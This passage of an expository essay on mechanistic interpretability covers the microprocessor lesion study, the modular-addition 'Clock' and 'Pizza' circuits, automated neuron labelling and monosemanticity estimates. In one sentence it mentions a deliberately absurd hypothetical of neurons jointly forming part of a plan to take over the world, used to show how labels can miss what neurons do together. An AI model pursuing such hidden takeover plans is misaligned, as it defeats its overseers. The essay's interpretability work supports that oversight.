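Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because the game's rules and pictures are not in the chip but in its program, which the chip carries out one instruction at a time. A transistor might belong to an adder that only one of the three games needs while it starts up, and a fourth game might well need it too.

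The experiment also tests less than it seems to. A game that draws its first frame could still crash a minute later, so the 1,565 transistors with no effect aren't necessarily useless. Forcing a transistor on is also closer to steering than to ablation. A transistor that a game never uses could stop it by sending a stray signal along a shared wire, so a failure doesn't prove that the game normally depends on that transistor.

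Jonas and Kording next looked for transistors "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as neurons in the visual system are tuned to edges. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared every transistor's recent spike rate with that brightness. A few transistors followed it closely. The paper shows five of these, and none directly helps set a pixel's brightness. Their activity and the brightness probably both changed with the stage of the game.

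The curve detectors in InceptionV1 passed a stricter test than a recording of Space Invaders allows, because Cammarata and colleagues could draw an arc and change only its orientation.

Methods that covered larger parts of the chip did a little better. Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Someone who found these signals would still know almost nothing about how the chip processes information.

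### Better inputs and a better level of description

One objection is that the three games are poor inputs because each uses most of the chip's abilities at once. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and write that the damage experiments would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. They kept to the games because neuroscientists can hardly ever get an animal to do anything so simple.

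Suppose the chip runs a program that only adds. The program adds binary numbers column by column and carries a 1 to the next column when both digits are 1. If damage to one transistor blocks the carry out of the lowest column, 1 + 2 still gives 3, but 1 + 1 gives 0, 3 + 1 gives 2 and 3 + 3 gives 4. The answer is wrong only when both numbers are odd, and then it is always too small by 2. This pattern of errors points to the lost carry, whereas "Donkey Kong doesn't start" could have hundreds of causes.

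Another reply is that single transistors are the wrong level of description. An adder contains many transistors, but its output depends on its inputs in a simple way that an experimenter could discover. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. They also suggest comparing several processors and using methods for finding parts within parts.

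These are good replies, but an experimenter who can write a program that only adds, and who knows to look for a binary adder, has most of the explanation before the experiment starts. Even a complete account of the adder would not show what the chip is for. Its designers meant it to run whatever program it was given, but an observer who had seen it run only three games might reasonably decide that it was a games machine.

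### Addition as rotation

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and must give (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the answer is 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of these and could examine its behaviour on all of them.

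People do similar arithmetic when they read a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because the hour hand passes 12 and starts again. The network places its numbers on circles in much the same way. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by

cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113.

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a full turn. To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles. It has only the coordinates to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough:

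cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. The last step needs only a weighted sum with fixed weights cos(wc) and sin(wc), which an output layer can easily compute. No separate step is needed to calculate the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

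A clock with 12 numbers and k = 1 makes a convenient example, since each number adds 30 degrees. Take 10 + 5, which should give 3. The number 10 lies at 300 degrees, with coordinates (½, −√3/2), and 5 lies at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−√3/2, ½). The identities give

cosine: ½ × (−√3/2) − (−√3/2) × ½ = 0

sine: (−√3/2) × (−√3/2) + ½ × ½ = 1.

The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees, the position of 3, so 3 scores 1. The numbers 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

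The right answer's lead over 2 and 4 is small, and with 113 numbers it nearly disappears. At any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The wrong answers that score 0.998 are different at each frequency, so their high scores don't add together. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number just above it about −2.

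### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activations repeat at regular intervals as the input numbers increase. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that represent those numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strongly present, and later parts of the network used five of them.

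If the formula is right, the weights from the neurons to the output should be built from ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. These waves reproduced the weights with an error below 0.55%. Each wave also defines a direction in the neurons' activations, along which the formula predicts cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along those directions. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula made of waves of one frequency and products of two such waves.

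The researchers then changed the network to see whether it used what they had found.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, so the network without the ten directions does worse than guessing. Keeping only those directions halves the network's original loss. In a separate test, removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raises the loss considerably, while removing other frequencies does no harm.

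Nobody has reported this kind of replacement test for the hand-set curve detectors. The test is good evidence for a claim about role, because the formula predicted which changes would hurt. However, the formulas were fitted to the neurons' activations, so they are less independent than Chris Olah's hand-set weights. The other 79 neurons still have no simple description.

### How the circle formed during training

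Networks that learn this task often show grokking. They get every training example right early on but fail on new ones, and much later they quite suddenly get the new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues used their formula to find out what happens in between. At many points in training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies in its output, and how well without them.

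For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples and did not use the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it increasingly relied on them, though its ordinary loss hardly changed on training or new examples. From then until about 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded from the weights, and accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%.

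Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do little to reduce the training loss. The circular method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it once it works. With less weight decay the change took much longer, and without any pressure towards smaller weights the networks did not grok. The training record therefore explains fairly convincingly why the network kept the circular method, which is evidence of a selected effect and not only of a causal role.

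### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can arrange numbers in circles and still add them in another way. They trained transformers on addition mod 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can weight the two input numbers differently depending on what they are. Others had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Some networks of each kind arranged the numbers in circles and learned to add perfectly.

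Zhong and colleagues named the method described above the Clock. It needs to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, and they argue that ordinary attention makes this possible. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two points or, equivalently, find their midpoint. The midpoint has the coordinates

x = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

y = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2).

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore has to work out which line a midpoint is on, rather like finding the right slice of a pizza, and Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza. The line is at half the angle of a + b, so the network must double the angle. Absolute values can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In the simplest version, the network computes

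p = |x| − |y| and q = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2,

and the point (p, q) lies roughly in the direction of a + b. Neurons with a ReLU can produce absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trained networks used a more complicated version of the same idea.

The two methods give different scores on the 12-number clock:

| Sum | Midpoint (x, y) | (p, q) | Pizza score of the right answer | Clock score of the right answer |
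|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | (0.68, 0.68) | (0, 0.97) | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | (−0.18, −0.18) | (0, 0.26) | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0 + 6 = 6 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. It falls as the two numbers move apart on the circle, and it is zero when they lie on opposite sides, because their midpoint is then at the centre of the circle, which is not in any single slice.

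The networks with fixed attention had this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one of them to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%. The restricted network answered only 32.8% of sums correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, because numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. The network with ordinary attention answered every sum correctly with three circles, and its score for the right answer did not depend on a − b.

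A second test measured the effect of slightly changing the representation of a or of b. If the network only adds the two, the same change should have the same effect whether it is applied to a or b. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing a depends on b. The similarity of the effects was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

Someone who found the circles in both networks and looked no further would have explained both the same way. The circles show how a network represents its inputs, but they don't determine what it does with them. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged their numbers in circles, and about a tenth of the deeper ones did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

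### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that a single, more abstract description covers the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, it is 3, 7 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, it must be 3, because neither 7 nor 11 is divisible by 3.

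The theorem doesn't apply directly to 59 or 113 because they are prime and can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and that the output layer picks out the number common to all the groups. If so, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the results from their networks closely followed that curve. When the modulus was 66, which isn't prime, the networks also tended to use frequencies that matched its factors.

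They also found a simpler description of the neurons. Before the ReLU, nearly every neuron in the first layer receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. Nanda and colleagues had found products, but they measured the neurons after the ReLU, which creates products when applied to a sum of waves, so both descriptions can be right. If the simpler one holds for the neurons' inputs, the neurons do most of the multiplying and attention does less of it than Zhong and colleagues supposed.

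Later that year, several of the same researchers published *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and plotted the inputs to the neurons of one frequency in each. Both plots showed the Pizza's filled disc rather than the thin circle that the Clock requires. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. The team concludes that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice" and that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm.

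The evidence for a shared first stage is strong, but the outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues measured a clear dependence on a − b in one network and very little in the other. The network from 2023 that adds mod 113 is hard to classify as a Pizza. The Clock formula explained 95% of the variation in its outputs, but would have explained only 8/π², or about 81%, if those outputs had followed the Pizza formula exactly. Something in that network must cancel much of the dependence on a − b, even if its neurons start from the same disc.

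Whether this makes one algorithm or two depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues point out that programmers use one name for a search procedure whether it stores its data in a list or a queue. Hu and colleagues recommend checking which level of description stays the same across independently trained networks, since an explanation can be stable at a higher level while the parts that carry it out change. By that standard the abstract description has done well so far. But unlike the Pizza formula, it doesn't predict that 10 + 5 will be harder than 1 + 2.

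Some details are still unresolved, even for this tiny network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by running every input through the neurons, but didn't explain how the neurons do it. The paper tries to explain this. McCracken and colleagues don't know why networks that learn their own representation of the inputs use so few frequencies, when simpler networks use nearly all of them.

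### Why the network was easier to explain than the chip

Jonas and Kording had every connection in the chip and could record or change any transistor, and Nanda and colleagues could do the same with any weight, so complete access does not explain the difference. Both teams also had prior knowledge of their system, but Jonas and Kording set theirs aside to see whether the methods would recover it, while Nanda and colleagues used theirs throughout.

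The network has 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check a formula against every one. The chip can run an unlimited number of programs, and the experiments covered only the first seconds of three. The network also performs only one task, so almost everything in it contributes to the same calculation.

The largest difference was probably that researchers had a hypothesis about the network precise enough to be proved wrong. The claim that the network adds angles at five frequencies implies particular numbers in the weights and predicts which ablations should be harmless, while the claim that a transistor is involved in Donkey Kong implies almost nothing. Such a precise hypothesis may be available only when mathematicians have already worked out a method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other operations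 with remainders, not all of which have a known formula, and found them harder to analyse exactly. It used cruder measures, such as how few frequencies dominate the weights, and the most useful measure varied with the operation.

Knowing the task doesn't guarantee the right explanation either. McCracken and colleagues describe a similar case with networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list). One team explained these networks with a generalised form of the method for adding. Another team trained networks under identical conditions and found that they used a different method, based on sorting the permutations into groups.

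If the inputs were labelled 0 to 112, someone who didn't know the task could easily work out that the network adds without looking inside it. They could list its answers to all 12,769 questions and see the pattern within minutes. If the labels were arbitrary symbols, the circles would help, because the positions of the symbols around a circle would suggest that the network combines rotations. The interpreter could identify the symbol for 0, since adding it changes nothing. They could never identify the symbol for 1, because doubling every number mod 113, or multiplying by any other number from 1 to 112, leaves all the sums correct.

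In practice, the discovery lay somewhere between these cases. Tom Lieberum, a co-author, noticed the regular waves inside the network before anyone had the formula, and Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. This feature was the clue, and knowing that the network did addition presumably helped them see what it meant. Most people who interpret larger models have less knowledge of the task to guide them, because a language model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku does thousands of things besides addition.

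Even the full explanation covers only the network's calculation and behaviour, not its intended purpose. Nanda and colleagues trained it to add numbers mod 113 so that they could study grokking, and an interpreter who had only the finished weights could not learn this.

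## Describing the neurons of language models automatically

The network that adds has 512 MLP neurons and performs one task. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons and learned to predict all kinds of text from the web. A person studying one neuron a day would need over 800 years to study them all. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron and then test the labels. Labelling on this scale is now routine. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users.

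### Predicting activations from a label

GPT-4 first reads a few short passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation written next to each token on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a label, such as "names of ships". Then GPT-4 starts afresh with only the label and some new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. If the real activations are x₁ to xₙ, with mean x̄, and the predictions are y₁ to yₙ, with mean ȳ, the label's score is their correlation,

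r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Suppose a neuron responds to ships and, less strongly, to weddings, but its label mentions only ships. On six tokens its activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0), with the 8 on a ship and the 6 on a wedding. GPT-4 predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0) from the label. The means are 2.33 and 1.67, the top of the fraction is 56.7, and the bottom is √(67.3 × 83.3), or 74.9, so the score is about 0.76.

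That score is high for a label that leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. Bills and colleagues used 0.7 as their threshold for a good label, because a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the activations. If weddings activated the neuron at 3 instead of 6, the score would rise to 0.93, so leaving out a weak second meaning lowers the score only slightly. Leaving out a meaning that doesn't occur in the test passages doesn't lower it at all. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

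Only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons had a label that scored above 0.7 on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. On random passages alone, about 0.2% did. Labels by human contractors also scored poorly, so the low scores were not due only to how GPT-4 wrote labels. Many of the neurons may have had several meanings, as Bills and colleagues thought. But a low score can also mean that a short phrase is too crude to describe a neuron with one meaning, or that GPT-4 made bad predictions from a good label.

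### A cheaper score

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now use a detection score, which only requires a judge to decide whether a passage activates the neuron. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, has a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a label from a neuron's strongest examples. The model then reads 20 new passages, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't, and uses the label to tell them apart. The score is the model's accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5.

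The paper tests a transformer designed to have few neurons active at once. Labels for 100 of its neurons, picked at random, scored 0.866 on average, 43% better than labels for an ordinary transformer with the same loss. That implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary one. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

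A label can score near 0.87 and still be seriously incomplete. If a label fits seven of the 10 active passages and none of the silent ones, the judge gets 17 of 20 right and the score is 0.85, even though the label misses 30% of the passages that activate the neuron. A label can also be too broad without losing any points. For a neuron that responds only to horses, the label "animals" could score 1 unless some of the silent passages mentioned other animals.

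Scores also depend on which active passages are used in the test. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) scored labels for units that they had trained to capture the effects of fine-tuning. The labels scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the passages that activated the units most, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on passages drawn evenly from all those that activated them. If half the test passages didn't activate the unit and the judge never wrongly accepted one of these, a score of 0.71 would mean that it recognised 42% of the active ones. Labels for the model's ordinary neurons scored 0.80, but the team tested them only on the neurons' strongest passages, so we don't know how much lower they would have scored on an even draw.

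### Labels from a neuron's effects

All of these labels come from the text that activates a neuron. Researchers can also label it by its effect on the model's output. An MLP neuron with activation a adds a·d to the residual stream, where d is a fixed vector of output weights. The model scores each possible next token t with another fixed vector, uₜ. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the neuron therefore changes the score of token t directly by

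a (d · uₜ).

Sorting the vocabulary by d · uₜ lists the tokens that the neuron promotes and suppresses, without requiring any text. The list covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output, so it is most useful for neurons in late layers. A neuron in an early layer acts mostly through later layers, and steering is a better way to find that effect.

The two kinds of label can be very different. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic. An automatic tool found that it also had unrelated functions, but in many of those passages the next word was "boat". The tool used only the text before that word, so it missed what the passages had in common.

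Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, describe neurons that respond to particular tokens and then delete information about those tokens from the residual stream. A label naming the token would correctly identify what the neuron responds to but mislead readers about its role. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies neurons by the relation between what they read and what they write. A neuron strengthens a signal if it writes in the direction it reads and weakens it if it writes in the opposite direction.

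A list of the tokens a neuron promotes can also fail to show what the neuron does. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five copies of a model trained from different random starts, and found that 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies. Some of these neurons switch off attention heads, and others change how certain the model is about the next token. A neuron that makes the model less certain in general doesn't have to promote any particular token, so its list would probably look like nonsense.

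### Patterns that hold in only one dataset

High scores can also come from testing a label on the same kind of text that suggested it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT. The sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple theme, but those from another suggested a different theme. The same thing happened with directions that combined several neurons.

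A direction in BERT's activation space can seem to represent different concepts in different datasets, partly because of the geometry of that space. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of English sentences, and different datasets occupy different regions of the space. The sentences furthest along a direction within one region lie near each other, so they tend to be similar in ways that have little to do with the direction. They might all be about money in a collection of questions from a website, and all about songs in an encyclopedia.

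Holding back some passages for the test doesn't solve this problem if they come from the same collection. The label "money" would predict the neuron's activations on the held-back questions quite well and fail only on other kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets.

### Testing the best labels

Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took high-scoring labels and treated each as a claim that the neuron activates on all text about a concept and on no other text. Such a claim can fail on precision, the share of the neuron's activations that fit the label, or on recall, the share of text fitting the label that activates the neuron. If a neuron labeled "years" activates on 40 passages, 30 of which mention a year, the label's precision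 is 75%. If the test contains 60 passages that mention a year, its recall is 50%.

Bills and colleagues chose many of their passages because the neuron activated strongly on them, which makes low recall hard to notice. Huang and colleagues instead wrote test text to fit the label, so they could see how often the neuron did not activate when it should have. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates.

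They also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their labels implied. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years" and the model is completing "The year after 1998 is". An experimenter can replace the neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2003 is". If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, its answer should move towards 2004. In tests like this, the neurons had little or no effect.

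The result about precision and recall is more damaging to the labels than the one about effects. The experiments on the sentiment neuron showed that a network can store the same information in many places, so changing one neuron may do nothing even when its label is right. But this redundancy doesn't explain errors in describing what activates a neuron, which is what the labels were supposed to do.

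### From 1.7% to 90%

These results persuaded many researchers that neurons were the wrong units to label. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reported another discouraging result for a small one-layer model. As Cammarata recounts, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's interpretability scale, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Cammarata is far more optimistic in an essay of October 2026. He and his colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They estimate that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata also estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

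| Model and year | Share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% of neurons | Labels whose predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real activations |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of 500 neurons | Neurons judged to have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% of poles | Poles judged to have one main job, with offshoots allowed |

Zvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The two GPT-2 XL figures are the most useful to compare, because the network's weights have not changed. The sample is also large enough that chance alone would move a figure of 70% by only about four points either way. So the increase must come from better tools, a more lenient criterion, or both.

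The criterion changed. In 2023 a neuron passed only if GPT-4 could use a short label to predict its activations, token by token. A neuron that responds only to sarcasm has one meaning, but it would fail this test if GPT-4 were bad at predicting how strongly it responds to each word. A neuron could also pass despite having a second meaning that its label left out. Scoring the new labels for the 500 neurons in the old way would easily show whether the results differ because of the criterion or because of the tools used in 2023. If about 70% scored above 0.7, the tools were the cause.

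The Qwen3 figure has a further complication, because a pole is only half a neuron. Each MLP neuron in Qwen3 computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and has the activation

a = SiLU(g) × u,

where SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u. The audit treats the two signs as separate poles, each with its own job. If every neuron responded to recipes when positive and to legal contracts when negative, all the poles would have one meaning and none of the neurons would. In GPT-2 XL this makes little difference, since its neurons can't go far below zero.

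Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions and never occur at the same time. But it means the 90% isn't a share of neurons.

### Better tools or looser standards

Some evidence suggests that better tools do matter. Zvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly responded to the letters "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr", and the Bengali, once translated, also seemed connected to "pr". A labelling tool from 2023 would probably have found three unrelated meanings.

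Other labels in the essay are harder to check. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, and he says neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common. Like "V shape", this label is convincing only if it predicts how the neuron responds to new examples, including passages about bargains that disappoint and expensive purchases that turn out well.

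Neel Nanda thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. *NeuronScope* (2026), which appeared nine months before the essay, also treats polysemantic neurons as a common problem. It uses several cooperating models to describe their separate meanings, on the grounds that a single attempt at a label misses them.

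Cammarata largely accepts that the figure depends on the standard. He writes that it changes with the depth of the layer, what the auditor regards as one thing, and especially how weak an activation can be and still count. The Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He estimates that nearer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations in the small samples he has studied more closely. He included an overall figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he thinks the reasons why things share a neuron matter far more.

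This is a fair answer about the precise number, but it doesn't settle whether weak activations matter. Heimersheim worries that the strongest examples lead to a plausible but incomplete explanation. Weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones, as they were for the curve detector 3b:379, and a model could combine many of them to compute something that can't be seen in the strong examples. The obvious experiment is to set only a neuron's weak activations to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts.

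Even a complete set of correct labels might not reveal what the neurons do together. Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's concern with a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects and another for socks together form part of a plan to take over the world. Neither label would hint at the plan, so an interpreter would have to find out how later parts of the model use the two neurons in combination.

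### Five criteria for one meaning

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "monosemantic", which researchers use for a unit with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria in current research:

- the unit activates on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description covers its behaviour;
- it plays a single causal role in the computation;
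- it can't be split into smaller components.

A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a neuron might respond only to dates, while the model uses it both to predict the next year in a list and to recognise historical writing.

The paper argues that only two requirements define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that has a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either evidence that a unit has a single meaning or properties that make it easy for people to understand.

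If this is right, none of the percentages in the table measures monosemanticity directly, because they all rest mainly on what activates the neurons. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that came to respond to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". To test whether it has one meaning, an experimenter could set it to the same activation in a passage with "iy" and in a passage about home repairs, then compare the effects on later layers. If the effects were the same, the model would be treating both as one signal. If later layers reacted differently because of other neurons, two variables would be sharing the neuron.

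Some evidence on whether to split neurons comes from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using units that are rarely active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". When a method is free to choose other directions but still returns a neuron, this suggests that splitting the neuron would not help.

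*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) addresses the lack of agreed measurements, noting that lists of neurons have lacked a stated threshold and that readings have not carried over between studies. It proposes treating a reading as a measurement, which requires researchers to declare the population of inputs, the unit, the resolution and the conditions under which others may use the reading. Neither the 1.7% nor the 90% figure came with all of this information in a comparable form.

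### How many neurons a prediction needs

Neurons that each have one meaning could still be hard to use if every prediction depended on too many of them. Curt Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested for this problem in the essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), describes the test and applies it to 23 open models. Nobody has formally reviewed this replication.

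Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In every layer, the researchers kept the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, about 7.8%, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

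The 7.8% leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and was left unchanged. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. If the neurons are chosen from one pool that includes the shared expert, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of the 23 models needed with the rise in loss fixed at 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

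| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons to consider for a single token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. This casts some doubt on the hope that larger models will be easier to interpret. Even if every neuron in the largest model had a perfect label, an interpreter would have to consider 286,000 labels for a single token.

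The true requirement may be lower, because the test ranks neurons by activation rather than effect, so a very active neuron with small output weights can displace a more influential one. Interpreters also seldom need to explain everything about a prediction. A much smaller circuit may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as why the model chose a plural verb, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work with showing that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to the model's behaviour.

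The choice of a mixture-of-experts model may also have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. This may be partly because each expert processes only certain tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. That check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata, however, finds dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives tentative evidence, based on a handful of examples read by hand, that some features are combinations of a few neurons within one expert.

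The test measures how concentrated the activity is, not whether each neuron has one meaning. A model whose neurons each had several unrelated meanings could also pass it, as long as few neurons were active at once.

### Counting labels to learn what training changed

People sometimes use large numbers of labels to draw conclusions about a whole model. Hu, Ward and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to reason at length before answering. They started from two related models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. At each layer they trained a small extra network T so that

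MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x).

The units of T represent only what fine-tuning changed in the MLP layers. A language model sorted 7,000 of these units into classes based on the text that activated them.

About 48% of the units looked like those of any language model, responding to punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% seemed directly related to reasoning, for example by responding when the model rechecks an assumption. Based on these figures, the fine-tuning may have added more knowledge of technical subjects than new ways of reasoning, though the researchers call the count a rough measure, since it gives every unit the same weight regardless of how much it affects the output.

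Such a count could be misleading, because a small group of units was responsible for the most visible difference between the two models. Reasoning models often write "wait" before reconsidering an answer, and Hu, Ward and colleagues traced this habit to 2.4% of the units. Removing those units from the extra networks shortened the answers by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of the four tests. Suppressing them in the fine-tuned model itself also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. The researchers had to ablate the units to learn that most of the extra length did little for accuracy.

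## Features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet

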